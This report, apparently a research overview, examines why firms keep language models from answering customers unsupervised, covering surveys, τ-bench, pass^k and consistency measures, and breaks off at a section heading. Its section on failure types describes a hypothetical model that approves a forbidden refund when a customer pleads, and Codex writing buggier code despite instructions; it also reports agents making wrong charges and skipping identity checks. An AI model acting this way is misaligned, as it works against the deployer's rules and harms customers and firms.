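# Why firms keep language models away from customers, and what that shows about trust

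## What it means to put a language model in front of customers

A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces its answers word by word. Employees use these models to draft letters, summarise files, search records and write code, and they normally read the result before acting on it. In a customer-facing deployment, the model's words or actions reach someone outside the firm, such as a passenger asking about a fare or a bank client who has lost a card. Many firms allow internal use with few restrictions but strictly control customer-facing use, even when they use the same model for both.

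Such a system usually involves two companies. The developer trains the model; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The deployer uses the model under its own name, and may be an airline or a shop with no AI researchers. Customers deal only with the deployer, and regulators mostly do too. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a firm is responsible for what its AI does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the system.

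### Scripts and models

Automated customer service is older than language models. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 review by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes how banks moved customers from branches to call centres, then to recorded phone menus, live chat and finally chatbots. About 98 million Americans used bank chatbots in 2022. Much of the industry still ran scripted chatbots, which offer a menu or scan messages for keywords, then give a reply written in advance. These programs may never recognise a dispute if the customer doesn't use the right words, and the CFPB collected complaints from people stuck in what it called "doom loops", unable to reach a person. However, a lawyer can read everything a scripted chatbot could say before it launches.

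A language model has no such file. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This lets a model handle phrasings that nobody foresaw, but it also means the same question can get different answers. A firm can switch off the deliberate randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, but the answers can still vary. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each test task five times, at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it, and found that some models succeeded on one run and failed on another. Tiny rounding differences, which can vary with the load on the server, are enough to change which token is picked.

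Many products combine fixed rules with a language model. Aaron Holmes and Kevin McLaughlin of The Information reported that executives at Salesforce, a business-software company, had begun telling customers that its AI product, Agentforce, sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, a Salesforce marketing executive blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions. Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Salesforce responded by calling this account an oversimplification of its approach. Whatever the company's confidence in the models, it makes sense to use fixed rules for the steps that must come out the same way every time and a model for the conversation around them.

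### Retrieval and tools

A model trained on public text contains little or nothing about a particular shop's current returns policy. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search component finds relevant passages in the company's own documents and adds them to the model's input before it writes an answer. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) point out in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this makes invented statements less frequent but doesn't eliminate them, and that a reader cannot tell an invented statement from one supported by the documents. In one of their examples, the source passage mentions a possible 15-year prison term. The model's summary reports the 15 years correctly but adds an arrest on March 26, a date with no support in the source.

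How often a model invents an answer depends heavily on the model and on how much text it has to work through. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) gave 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) sets of documents and asked, among other things, about people and details that the documents did not contain. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and other top models did so 5 to 7% of the time. With 200,000 tokens, all eleven models that could take in that much did so more than 10% of the time. Most customers do not ask trick questions like these, and the models are now old. The increase with length will probably hold up better than the exact rates, and it is a concern for any firm whose policies fill a few hundred pages.

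While retrieval changes what a model can say, tools let it take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. This report calls a language model with such tools an agent. To issue a refund, the model only has to write a short structured line that names a function and an amount, and ordinary software carries it out. An employee can correct a wrong sentence by email the next morning, but a wrong payment is harder to fix because the money has already left the account.

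*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard the combination is by testing agents in a simulated bank. The bank has 698 documents covering products, internal procedures and tools, and an agent can use some of the tools only after finding them in the documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the agent must cancel it instead because of the rules for that card and the customer's transaction history. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. In March 2026 the best system completed about a quarter of the tasks. When the researchers gave agents the right documents, the best score was still only 39.7%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules. Scores have risen quickly since, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max now leads the leaderboard for Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. The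 researchers steered many of the conversations toward edge cases, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary enquiries.

### Five degrees of exposure

A firm can give a model less freedom than the model could handle. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and grade it by the user's role, from an operator who directs everything to an observer who can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea vehicles. They fit customer service imperfectly, because the user is the customer, who has not read the staff handbook and has a stake in the answer. The user's role matters less to the firm than whether anyone on its own side sees the output before it takes effect.

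Suppose a customer bought a kettle in an online sale for £80 and wants her money back after 45 days because she has changed her mind. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, or 60 days around Christmas, but the longer period excludes sale items. The right answer is no, but the model misses the exclusion and arrives at yes.

When a language model is used only internally, an employee asks it the customer's question and then writes the reply himself. He can catch a mistake in the model's answer by checking the policy page, and if he does, the shop loses only a few minutes of his time. Practitioners told Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues that many firms begin with internal use, where errors do less harm and oversight is closer (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026).

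At the next degree, the model writes the whole reply and an employee approves and sends it. This makes him the human in the loop, the person who checks the output before it takes effect. He can still catch the mistake, but the draft looks finished, and someone who approves forty an hour may well skim. If he misses it, the shop pays £80 or writes an embarrassing second email, just as it would if he had made the mistake himself.

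When a model can answer customers but has no power to act, no employee checks its answers before customers read them. If it wrongly promises a refund for a kettle, only the customer could object, and she has no reason to. A warehouse worker may notice that the kettle is excluded from refunds when it arrives, but by then the customer has paid the postage and counted on the money. The loss falls on her first and may then pass to the shop, as it did to Air Canada when a tribunal held the airline to its chatbot's wrong answer about a refund.

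A firm that permits actions within fixed limits might let the agent pay refunds of up to £100 and send larger ones to an employee. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so persuading the agent cannot change it. The £80 refund for the kettle is under the limit, so the agent pays it at once. Someone may find the error later in a sample of past cases, and the shop bears the loss. The shop also bears the loss on every other sale item for which the agent made the same mistake that week, because the limit caps the size of each refund but not how many the agent can pay.

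Letting the agent act without supervision also removes the limit on how much a mistake can cost. The agent decides, pays and closes the case, however expensive the item is. The shop learns of a mistake only from its accounts, if at all.

All of this assumes that the model wrongly approves a refund, an error that at least shows up in the shop's accounts. If the kettle had been an ordinary purchase, inside the 60 days, a wrongly refused refund would have cost the customer £80 and the shop nothing, and she would probably have believed the refusal. The CMA warns of much the same case, in which an agent does not always take an extended returns policy into account. Its remedy is a human in the loop, but the guidance mostly describes experienced staff who regularly review past exchanges, and they would find a pattern of errors only after some customers had lost money to it.

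The largest step on this scale is from drafts to direct answers. Rabanser and colleagues put coding assistants on the draft side, because a programmer approves the output before it takes effect, and customer-service chatbots on the direct-answer side, because their output is the final action.

### Trust, and what it depends on

Trust here means the willingness to let a model's output take effect unchecked. Researchers mostly define trust more broadly, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. This definition goes back to Mayer and colleagues in 1995 and appears in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* is closer to the commercial case. He holds that we can trust an object, such as a climbing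 rope, when we stop questioning whether it will do its job. A shop manager can likewise trust a model without believing it has goodwill, if she stops reading its emails before they go out.

Willingness is an attitude, and outsiders see only behaviour. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) points out that a study recording whether people follow an AI's advice measures reliance, which is not the same as trust. Trust and reliance can differ widely in firms. One firm might be willing to let its model answer customers but hold back because its insurer objects, while another might distrust its model and deploy it anyway because call-centre staff cost more.

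Whether a firm trusts its model also depends on the job it gives the model. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) makes risk a precondition of trust. A shop therefore trusts a model much more when it lets the model pay refunds than when it only lets it recite opening hours. The job also affects whether a given success rate is good enough. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still, as Rabanser and colleagues argue, be unacceptable on its own.

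### Three kinds of failure

When the shop refunds the kettle by mistake, the fault may lie in quite different places.

An alignment failure occurs when a model acts against what its deployer wants although it had the information and the ability to do otherwise. For example, a model whose retrieved text excludes sale items from refunds might apply that rule correctly to every polite request, but approve a refund when a customer pleads and threatens a bad review. This definition is based on *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex. It counts a model as misaligned if the model gives one output where the user would prefer another, could have produced the preferred one, and could tell which was wanted. Codex met this test because it wrote buggier code when the existing code contained bugs, even when instructed to write correct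 code. The paper acknowledges that a model may do worse on strange input because it is unable to do better.

A capability failure occurs when the model cannot do the task. For example, a customer's kettle arrives in two parcels, the return period runs from the second delivery, and the model miscounts the days no matter how carefully anyone words the question.

A deployment error is a fault in how the firm set up the system. In one example, a shop added an exclusion to its policy in November but left last year's policy page among the documents the model searches, so the model accurately repeats the old rule. Forgetting to set a limit on refunds is also a deployment error.

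The customer sees the same message in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, someone needs the retrieved text and the instructions, and has to rerun the request with changes.

### Why firms might hold back

One explanation for the caution is that models are too unreliable to speak or act unchecked, since a model that is usually right can still fail on a request it handled correctly the day before. Another is liability, because the firm must answer for what the model tells a customer and cannot blame the software. The third is commercial, in that many customers would rather deal with a person, and running a model, checking it and fixing its mistakes can cost as much as it saves.

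## How far firms hold back, according to surveys

All three explanations depend on the assumption that firms let employees use language models more freely than they let the models deal with customers. Few surveys test this directly. Most measure only whether a firm uses AI at all, and even those estimates vary widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that 88% of organisations used AI in 2025, and a Census Bureau estimate that about 5% of US businesses did in February 2024. Growth in AI use explains some of the gap, and differences in who responded explain some of it too. People who answer paid online surveys may not be the executives they claim to be, and whoever fills in the Census Bureau's form may not know what the rest of the firm is doing. Yotzov and colleagues asked almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany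 and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, and found that 69% of firms used AI.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", and adoption was about 18% at the end of 2025. A bookkeeper who summarises invoices with ChatGPT fits the new question much better than the old one, but neither version measures whether customers talk to a model.

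### Agents in production

*Measuring Agents in Production* gives the most detailed account of who uses these systems. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, mostly engineers. Their main results come from the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so many of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 people.

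Sixty-seven respondents named their system's primary users. These were employees for 35 systems (52%), external customers for 27 (40%) and other software for 5 (8%). Internal use leads by only eight systems, and the 27 built for customers show that not every firm refuses on principle to expose customers to agents.

Among the 20 interviewed teams, by contrast, 15 serve external users and five serve employees, but those external users belong to other businesses and are not members of the public. Pan and colleagues add that even external systems typically assist an expert, who checks the output. An engineer at a client company who reads an agent's suggestions is in much the same position as the shop employee who checks a draft about the kettle, not the customer who receives it.

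Of the 60 systems for which respondents reported the number of steps, 68% ran at most ten before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. That person may be the user rather than an employee. A chatbot that looks up an order, replies and waits for the customer's next message could count as tightly limited even if nobody at the firm has read the conversation.

Thirty-one respondents described how they evaluate their agents. Of these, 74% relied on people (experts, operators or end users) to judge whether the output was right, and about half used another language model as a judge, usually alongside people. These checks take place during development as well as in live use, so the 74% is not the share of systems in which someone approves every answer.

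Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of a system. One obstacle to building a benchmark set was that regulated industries publish little data a team could test on, and some teams spent months collecting and labelling their own examples. Another was that every client had its own tools and procedures, so a test built for one was of little use for the next. Without a benchmark set, a firm has no good estimate of how often its agent will fail before real people start using it, and letting employees use it first is one way to find out.

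Interviewees said they started internally, where mistakes do less harm, because they had not yet resolved problems of reliability, safety and security. Teams restricted outward-facing systems more tightly, citing trust and the economic consequences of errors. They let an agent search only chosen document stores, made it follow a fixed sequence of actions, and required a person's approval at critical steps. About half the surveyed systems had instructions of under 500 tokens, while some had more than 10,000. The interviews suggest that the very long instructions typically belong to client-facing agents that need extensive guardrails.

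Engineers also ranked their difficulties, though only 29 answered. Eleven put technical performance first, which includes reliability, speed and the ability to handle more users. Five chose compliance and user trust, and one chose transparency and governance. This suggests that firms hold back more because models are unreliable than because they fear liability, but the question went to the people who have to make the software work, and a firm's lawyers might well have ranked the same list differently.

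These percentages can't be generalized to all firms. Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, at events for people who build agents, and on social media, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They also looked for successful deployments. The 86 systems leave out companies that considered an agent for their customers and dropped the idea, as well as companies that never considered one, so the sample probably understates how often firms hold back. The researchers warn against treating their results as "fixed prevalence estimates". The interviews are more useful than the percentages here, because they record why particular teams held back and what they did about it.

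### Banks and other financial firms

An earlier survey of bankers found a much wider gap. American Banker's *Banks embrace AI, but not for customer communications* reported that 45% used generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) for general office tasks and 23% used it to communicate directly with customers. Most respondents would trust AI with routine enquiries from customers (69%) or employees (72%), but only 29% were using or planning to use it to help contact centres and service staff answer questions. American Banker thought regulation was the likely reason, citing the CFPB's warning about chatbots.

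These figures are now old. Arizent's *American Banker publishes its Unleashing the Power of AI research report* (2024), a release from the magazine's parent company, describes a survey of 127 banking professionals in January 2023. The year is probably a slip for 2024, since three-quarters of the respondents had used ChatGPT, which was barely two months old in January 2023. Only 37% of banks were then implementing generative AI at all, so some of their reluctance to use it with customers reflected a general reluctance to use it. Even so, office use was about twice as common as customer use. A survey of 56 financial institutions by the IIF (2025), the industry's global trade association, also found that firms were slow to adopt other companies' generative models in external-facing applications.

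The situation had changed by April 2026, when the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, a survey that separates customer support from internal uses. It includes answers from 352 financial firms, as well as AI vendors and regulators. For each of 28 uses of AI, firms reported whether they had fully deployed it or were still piloting or developing it. The last column here is calculated from those answers.

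| Use of AI | Fully deployed | In pilot or development | Fully deployed, as a share of firms that had started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 42% | 33% | 56% |
| Data and knowledge management | 30% | 39% | 43% |
| Process automation | 32% | 47% | 40% |
| Customer support | 27% | 46% | 37% |
| Human resources | 11% | 34% | 24% |

Exposure to customers does not seem to be the main thing holding firms back. Human resources, which involves no customers, ranks last, far behind customer support. Customer support is also nearly level with process automation, another internal use. It does trail software development by a long way, as we would expect if firms were keeping language models away from customers.

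Two other things may matter as much as whether customers use the model: how easily someone can check its work, and how much harm a mistake could do. Pan and colleagues note that code is a rare case in which software can test the result quickly, and code is where deployment has gone furthest. A model that helps decide who gets a job can do serious harm even if no customer uses it, and the Cambridge researchers point out that EU law classes such uses as high-risk.

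One weakness of the Cambridge figures is that they cover all kinds of AI, so "customer support" may include scripted chatbots and tools that suggest answers to call-centre staff. Another is that more than half of the 352 responses came from young financial-technology companies, 82% of which were at least piloting AI in customer support, compared with 67% of established institutions. Firms would look more cautious in a sample with more ordinary banks.

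EY, which surveys banks only about generative AI, found something similar in 2025. Its *How AI in banking can result in major transformative benefits* describes front-office uses as dominant among the applications that reach production. Banks had identified about as many possible uses in the front office as in the middle and back offices, but 43% of the uses they had implemented were in the front office and only 23% in the back office. But "front office" can cover an assistant that briefs a banker before a meeting as well as a chatbot that talks to account holders. The banks were still putting more money into internal applications than external ones.

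American Banker's *Banks, credit unions turn to AI for customer service boost* describes a 2025 survey of 130 bank and credit-union leaders. Except at community banks, leaders were broadly optimistic about AI's effect on customer experience. Respondents also feared that using AI with account holders could introduce bias or weaken relationships.

### Other industries

Outside finance, surveys tend to be larger but less helpful on this point. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents McKinsey's latest survey, which drew 1,719 respondents between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Of these, 47% said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise. Many of these chatbots probably assist staff rather than customers, since one of the report's authors compares spending on chatbots to spending on office productivity tools.

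McKinsey found that the share of organisations scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenues above $1 billion, and stayed at 22% among smaller ones. The shares within any single function are much lower. The highest are 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Service operations and marketing and sales, which probably have most of the customer-facing agents, are both below 10%. Internal functions are ahead, but not by much, and McKinsey does not separate agents that deal with customers from agents that help the staff who do.

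*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses Census Bureau survey answers from about 117,000 US businesses, collected from November 2025 into early 2026, with a response rate of around 10%. Among firms that used AI, the most common function was sales and marketing, at 52%, ahead of IT at 41%. Using AI in this function does not necessarily mean letting customers see its unreviewed output. The most common task for generative AI was writing or editing, and 66% of the firms used AI only to help with tasks that people still do. A firm counts towards the 52% even if its marketing assistant only polishes a newsletter with a model and reads every line before customers see it.

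### Blocking, restricting and forbidding

On 20 February 2025, Security Magazine ran the headline "97% of companies block or restrict generative AI usage", but the article doesn't include that finding. Its only 97% figure is the share of respondents whose companies planned to buy or build a generative AI product. That suggests most firms were willing to use the technology, while the headline suggests that almost none trust it.

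A press release from Fortanix (2025) reports that 97% of companies block or restrict generative AI. Fortanix sells data-security software, so it has an interest in firms' worries about data. The release does not connect the 97% with chatbots for customers, and the surrounding figures concern people using AI at work, including 64% who reach the tools through personal email accounts. It also combines blocking and restricting, so a company that bans every AI tool could count the same as one that only forbids staff to paste client records into ChatGPT.

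Fortanix's *2025 Executive Prerelease Document* describes a survey of 1,003 US executives in the late summer and early autumn of 2024. The sample was not typical of firms in general, because all the executives worked at organisations with revenues above $100 million and 44% were in technology. Large companies with a lot of data to protect are likely to have rules about AI. They can still use it heavily, and 95% of the professionals in the survey used some form of AI.

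Outright bans are rare, at least in Germany. *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* reports a representative survey of around 1,500 firms that ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, ran in March and April 2026. Only 4% of firms in the information economy, which includes IT, media and professional services, banned generative AI, as did 8% of manufacturers. Almost 60% of the information firms and 30% of the manufacturers provided it to their employees. Many of the rest allowed it explicitly or tolerated it without clear guidelines.

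ZEW's question, like the Fortanix figure, is about employees, so it supports only half of the premise, that internal use is fairly free, and doesn't show how the same firms treat their customers. A manufacturer that gives every engineer a chatbot but keeps all AI off its customer helpline would correctly count as permissive on ZEW's question.

### Pressure, spending and direction

The business-research firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 customer service and support leaders in October 2025, and 91% reported pressure from executives to implement AI. This isn't necessarily pressure to let a model answer customers unsupervised, since a tool that drafts replies for staff would also satisfy executives. But it is hard to believe that companies are generally averse to AI in customer service, and service departments that hold back often do so against their executives' wishes.

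In a separate survey of 199 service leaders in April and May 2026, Gartner (2026) found that spending on AI had risen by 38% while overall service budgets had grown by 2%. If all other spending had stayed flat, AI would have started at only about 5% of the budget. But Gartner's analyst says that leaders are shifting money from labour and overheads to technology, so the starting share may have been larger.

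The same leaders still rated live chat and the phone as their most valuable channels, but expected generative AI chatbots to overtake both within two years. That may be too soon, because executives seem to predict the direction of change better than its speed. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

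The surveys therefore support a weaker version of the premise. Firms do start with employees and set tighter limits on outward-facing systems, but a substantial minority already let AI deal with customers in some form, and the gap between internal and external use is smaller than the American Banker survey suggested. None of the surveys gives a year-on-year figure for customer-facing language models alone, so the evidence of change is indirect, but nearly all of it points towards more exposure. In the Cambridge survey, 46% of financial firms were piloting or developing AI for customer support. If only half of them go on to deploy it fully, full deployment in customer support will reach 50%, above the 42% for software development at the time of the survey.

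## The view that models are too unreliable to speak unsupervised

A language model that answers nine out of ten customer questions correctly can still be unfit to work without supervision. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton University, argue that average accuracy leaves out most of what a shop needs to know before relying on a model. It doesn't show whether the model fails on the same questions each time, whether rewording a question can make it fail, whether it gives any warning, or how much harm a failure does.

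The argument draws on industries where failures kill people. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and engineers in such fields prefer a system that fails predictably to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. They define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Nobody can yet calculate that probability for an agent, because nobody can list everything customers will ask, and people don't always agree on what counts as a failure. For example, an agent that pays the right refund but never checks who is asking has arguably failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure what they can, mostly by making agents repeat the same tasks.

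### How τ-bench works

Some of their tasks come from *τ-bench*, a test for customer-service agents designed by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) at Sierra, a company that sells such agents. In the retail version, the agent works for an invented shop with a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has tools to look things up or change the database, and must follow a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

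In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and says very little. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. She wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The agent has to work out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both figures, and refund the bottle to her credit card.

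Software grades the result by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the only correct final state, and by checking that both figures appear in the agent's messages. The agent can use any wording, but it fails if it makes any other change to the database. This is quick and objective, though it misses some mistakes. For example, an agent would pass even if it broke the policy by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

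The shop's software enforces some of the rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the agent has to apply the others itself. In the airline version, it must use a passenger's membership level and cabin class to work out how many bags she has to pay for, and the booking tool leaves that number up to the agent.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

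Yao and colleagues run each task several times. The customer's instructions stay the same, but the model that plays the customer words its messages differently each time, and the agent's output varies too. They then calculate pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes:

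pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task. Six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain no failure, so pass^2 for the task is 0.6.

Researchers who test models on coding usually prefer a more lenient measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits code because software can run every attempt and keep one that passes the tests. A customer normally gets one attempt, and the shop needs the model to succeed with the next customer too.

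Suppose two agents are both right 90% of the time. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. The erratic agent's pass^8, the average chance of succeeding at a task in all eight attempts, is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The steady agent's is 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result.

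Rabanser and colleagues measure the same difference with what they call outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. They divide this variance by 0.25, subtract the result from 1 to get (2p − 1)², and average that over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady agent therefore scores 1 overall, and the erratic agent scores 0.64.

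A shop can work around the steady agent's errors. If the agent always fails on returns that arrived in two parcels, the shop will discover this in testing and can add a software rule that sends those returns to an employee. Staff then handle a tenth of the requests, and the agent gets the rest right. No such rule helps with the erratic agent, because it may fail on any request. An employee would have to check everything it wrote to catch its errors, so the agent would go back to writing drafts.

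The shop also learns less from testing the erratic agent. If the shop runs each task five times, the erratic agent will succeed all five times on about 59% of them, and those tasks will look like tasks it has mastered. It will also give different answers to customers with identical cases. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that approves a refund request three times and refuses the same request twice, which could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

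This comparison is a little too favourable to the steady agent. Its failures are manageable only if the shop can recognise a two-parcel return before the agent deals with it, and until someone notices the problem, every customer with such a return gets the wrong answer. The shop can also reduce random errors, but not systematic ones, by having the agent decide each case three times and going with the majority. If the erratic agent's errors are independent, this raises its accuracy from 90% to about 97%. But it works only for decisions that software can compare, such as whether to pay a refund, and the shop can't hold the same conversation with a customer three times.

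### Two years of new models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, which an earlier audit had cleared of errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Every model attempted every task five times.

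The study has twelve measures under four dimensions. Consistency is how much repeated runs agree. To test robustness, the researchers reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed the format of the data. For predictability, they asked each agent after it finished how confident it was, then compared its stated confidence with the result. For safety, another language model searched the transcripts for broken rules, such as a wrong charge or a skipped identity check. They report safety separately from the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

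Over the two years, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Consistency barely improved. Agents that could solve a task often failed on another attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem and so vary more from run to run.

Most agents performed well despite broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. That is a problem in customer service, where one person writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan".

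Calibration, one of the predictability measures, improved noticeably. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A shop that wants to send doubtful cases to an employee also needs the agent to be less confident when it is wrong, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the shop choose which cases to check. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models.

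Recent models also broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. A refund limit like the kettle shop's would stop only the largest of these, since a £60 refund that should have been £40 would still be under the limit.

For customer service, these results are better than the overall finding suggests. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended. A returns desk is much more like τ-bench. But 26 tasks is a small sample, the researchers tried only one agent design on each benchmark, and they left out customers who deliberately try to trick the agent. An early preprint of the study also contained an error in the consistency calculation, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.

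### Assisting a person and acting alone

The same unreliability matters much less when someone checks the work. A programmer can delete a coding assistant's bad suggestion and ask again, which is annoying but does no damage. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this is how coding assistants became widespread while still inconsistent. A customer, however, may book a flight based on a chatbot's bad answer.

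This difference explains how a firm can let its employees use a model freely but keep it away from customers without contradicting itself. It also fits the survey evidence that financial firms have gone further with AI in software development than in customer support. But the argument depends on reviewers catching the errors, and Rabanser and colleagues tested only agents. An employee who skims draft emails is probably a weaker safeguard than a programmer who can run the code.

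They recommend requiring more reliability from agents that have more autonomy. A firm could set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to live use, much as an aircraft system must be certified before it enters service. They also warn that firms could misuse such scores to justify deploying an agent too early, by treating a good score as sufficient when it is only necessary.

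### Whether better models will remove the problem

Firms wouldn't need separate measures of reliability if they could wait for agents that never make mistakes, because such agents would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that current models are far from 100% accurate on realistic tasks. Below 100%, two equally accurate agents can differ in consistency as much as the erratic and steady agents do. Rabanser and colleagues also expect researchers to design harder benchmarks as models improve, so that models will stay short of perfect accuracy for the foreseeable future.

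That last point matters less to a firm than to a researcher, because the kettle shop's returns policy doesn't get harder every year, as benchmarks may. The mathematics also supports the optimists. An agent that is right 90% of the time must have a consistency of at least 0.64, the value for the erratic agent, whose failures are spread evenly over all tasks. At 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96. So on a simple enough job, rising accuracy will eventually make an agent consistent. How far today's agents are from that point is what matters.

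Some of the newest scores come from *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted each task in τ²-bench four times. τ²-bench is a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecoms company, some of whose customers have to carry out steps on their own devices. The third column below is calculated from the first and shows the result a completely erratic agent would get.

| Type of business | Success in a single attempt | Success in all four attempts | All four, if every task were equally risky | All four, with a workflow guide |
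|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64% | 46% | 17% | 62% |
| Retail | 80% | 60% | 41% | 61% |
| Telecoms | 38% | 19% | 2% | 61% |

In retail, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of its attempts, but it succeeded in all four attempts on only 60% of tasks. At the same accuracy, that second figure would be 80% if the model either always succeeded or always failed on a given task, and 41% if its failures were spread randomly across all attempts. GPT-5.4 is about halfway between the two, so a firm could find some of its failures in advance and send those cases to staff, but others would be unpredictable.

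GPT-5.4 is no longer one of the newest models, and its successors probably do better. Single-attempt scores have risen a good deal since 2024, when GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks, although a different model played the customer then. But even an agent that handled 99% of requests correctly would make about ten mistakes a day in a shop that received 1,000 requests a day. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many mistakes the shop's employees make, but Rabanser and colleagues compare models only with one another.

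Firms can also make agents more reliable without waiting for a better model. Kang and colleagues turned each company's policy into a flow chart and had a second copy of GPT-5.4 follow the conversation, work out the next step and give it to the agent before the agent replied. If the agent tried to change an account before completing the required steps, the software blocked the first attempt. The last column of the table shows the results with this setup. The largest gain was in telecoms, where much of the policy is a fixed sequence of steps. The setup made almost no difference in retail, where order rarely matters.

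The separate checker made the agent much more reliable. On a smaller set of 40 telecoms tasks, the agent completed 67.5% of the tasks in all four attempts with the checker, but only 32.5% when the researchers gave it the flow chart and left it to track its own progress. On a similar set of retail tasks, the agent did considerably worse with the flow chart alone than with no guide at all.

Training can also change reliability separately from accuracy. Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained small versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on retail tasks from τ-bench. One version learned only from successful conversations. It completed 27.6% of tasks in a single attempt, and its pass^4 was 12.2%. Another version learned from successful conversations that included a critic's comments on each step. It completed slightly fewer tasks in a single attempt, 26.1%, but its pass^4 was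 higher, at 16.5%. Both versions fail too often to deploy in a shop, but a firm choosing between them by average accuracy would pick the less reliable one.

Better models will probably reduce the problem, and faster for simple jobs than Rabanser and colleagues imply. For now, an agent's average score is a poor guide to whether it can work unsupervised, and a firm may have good reason to hold back an agent that is fairly accurate.

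### Trust in stages

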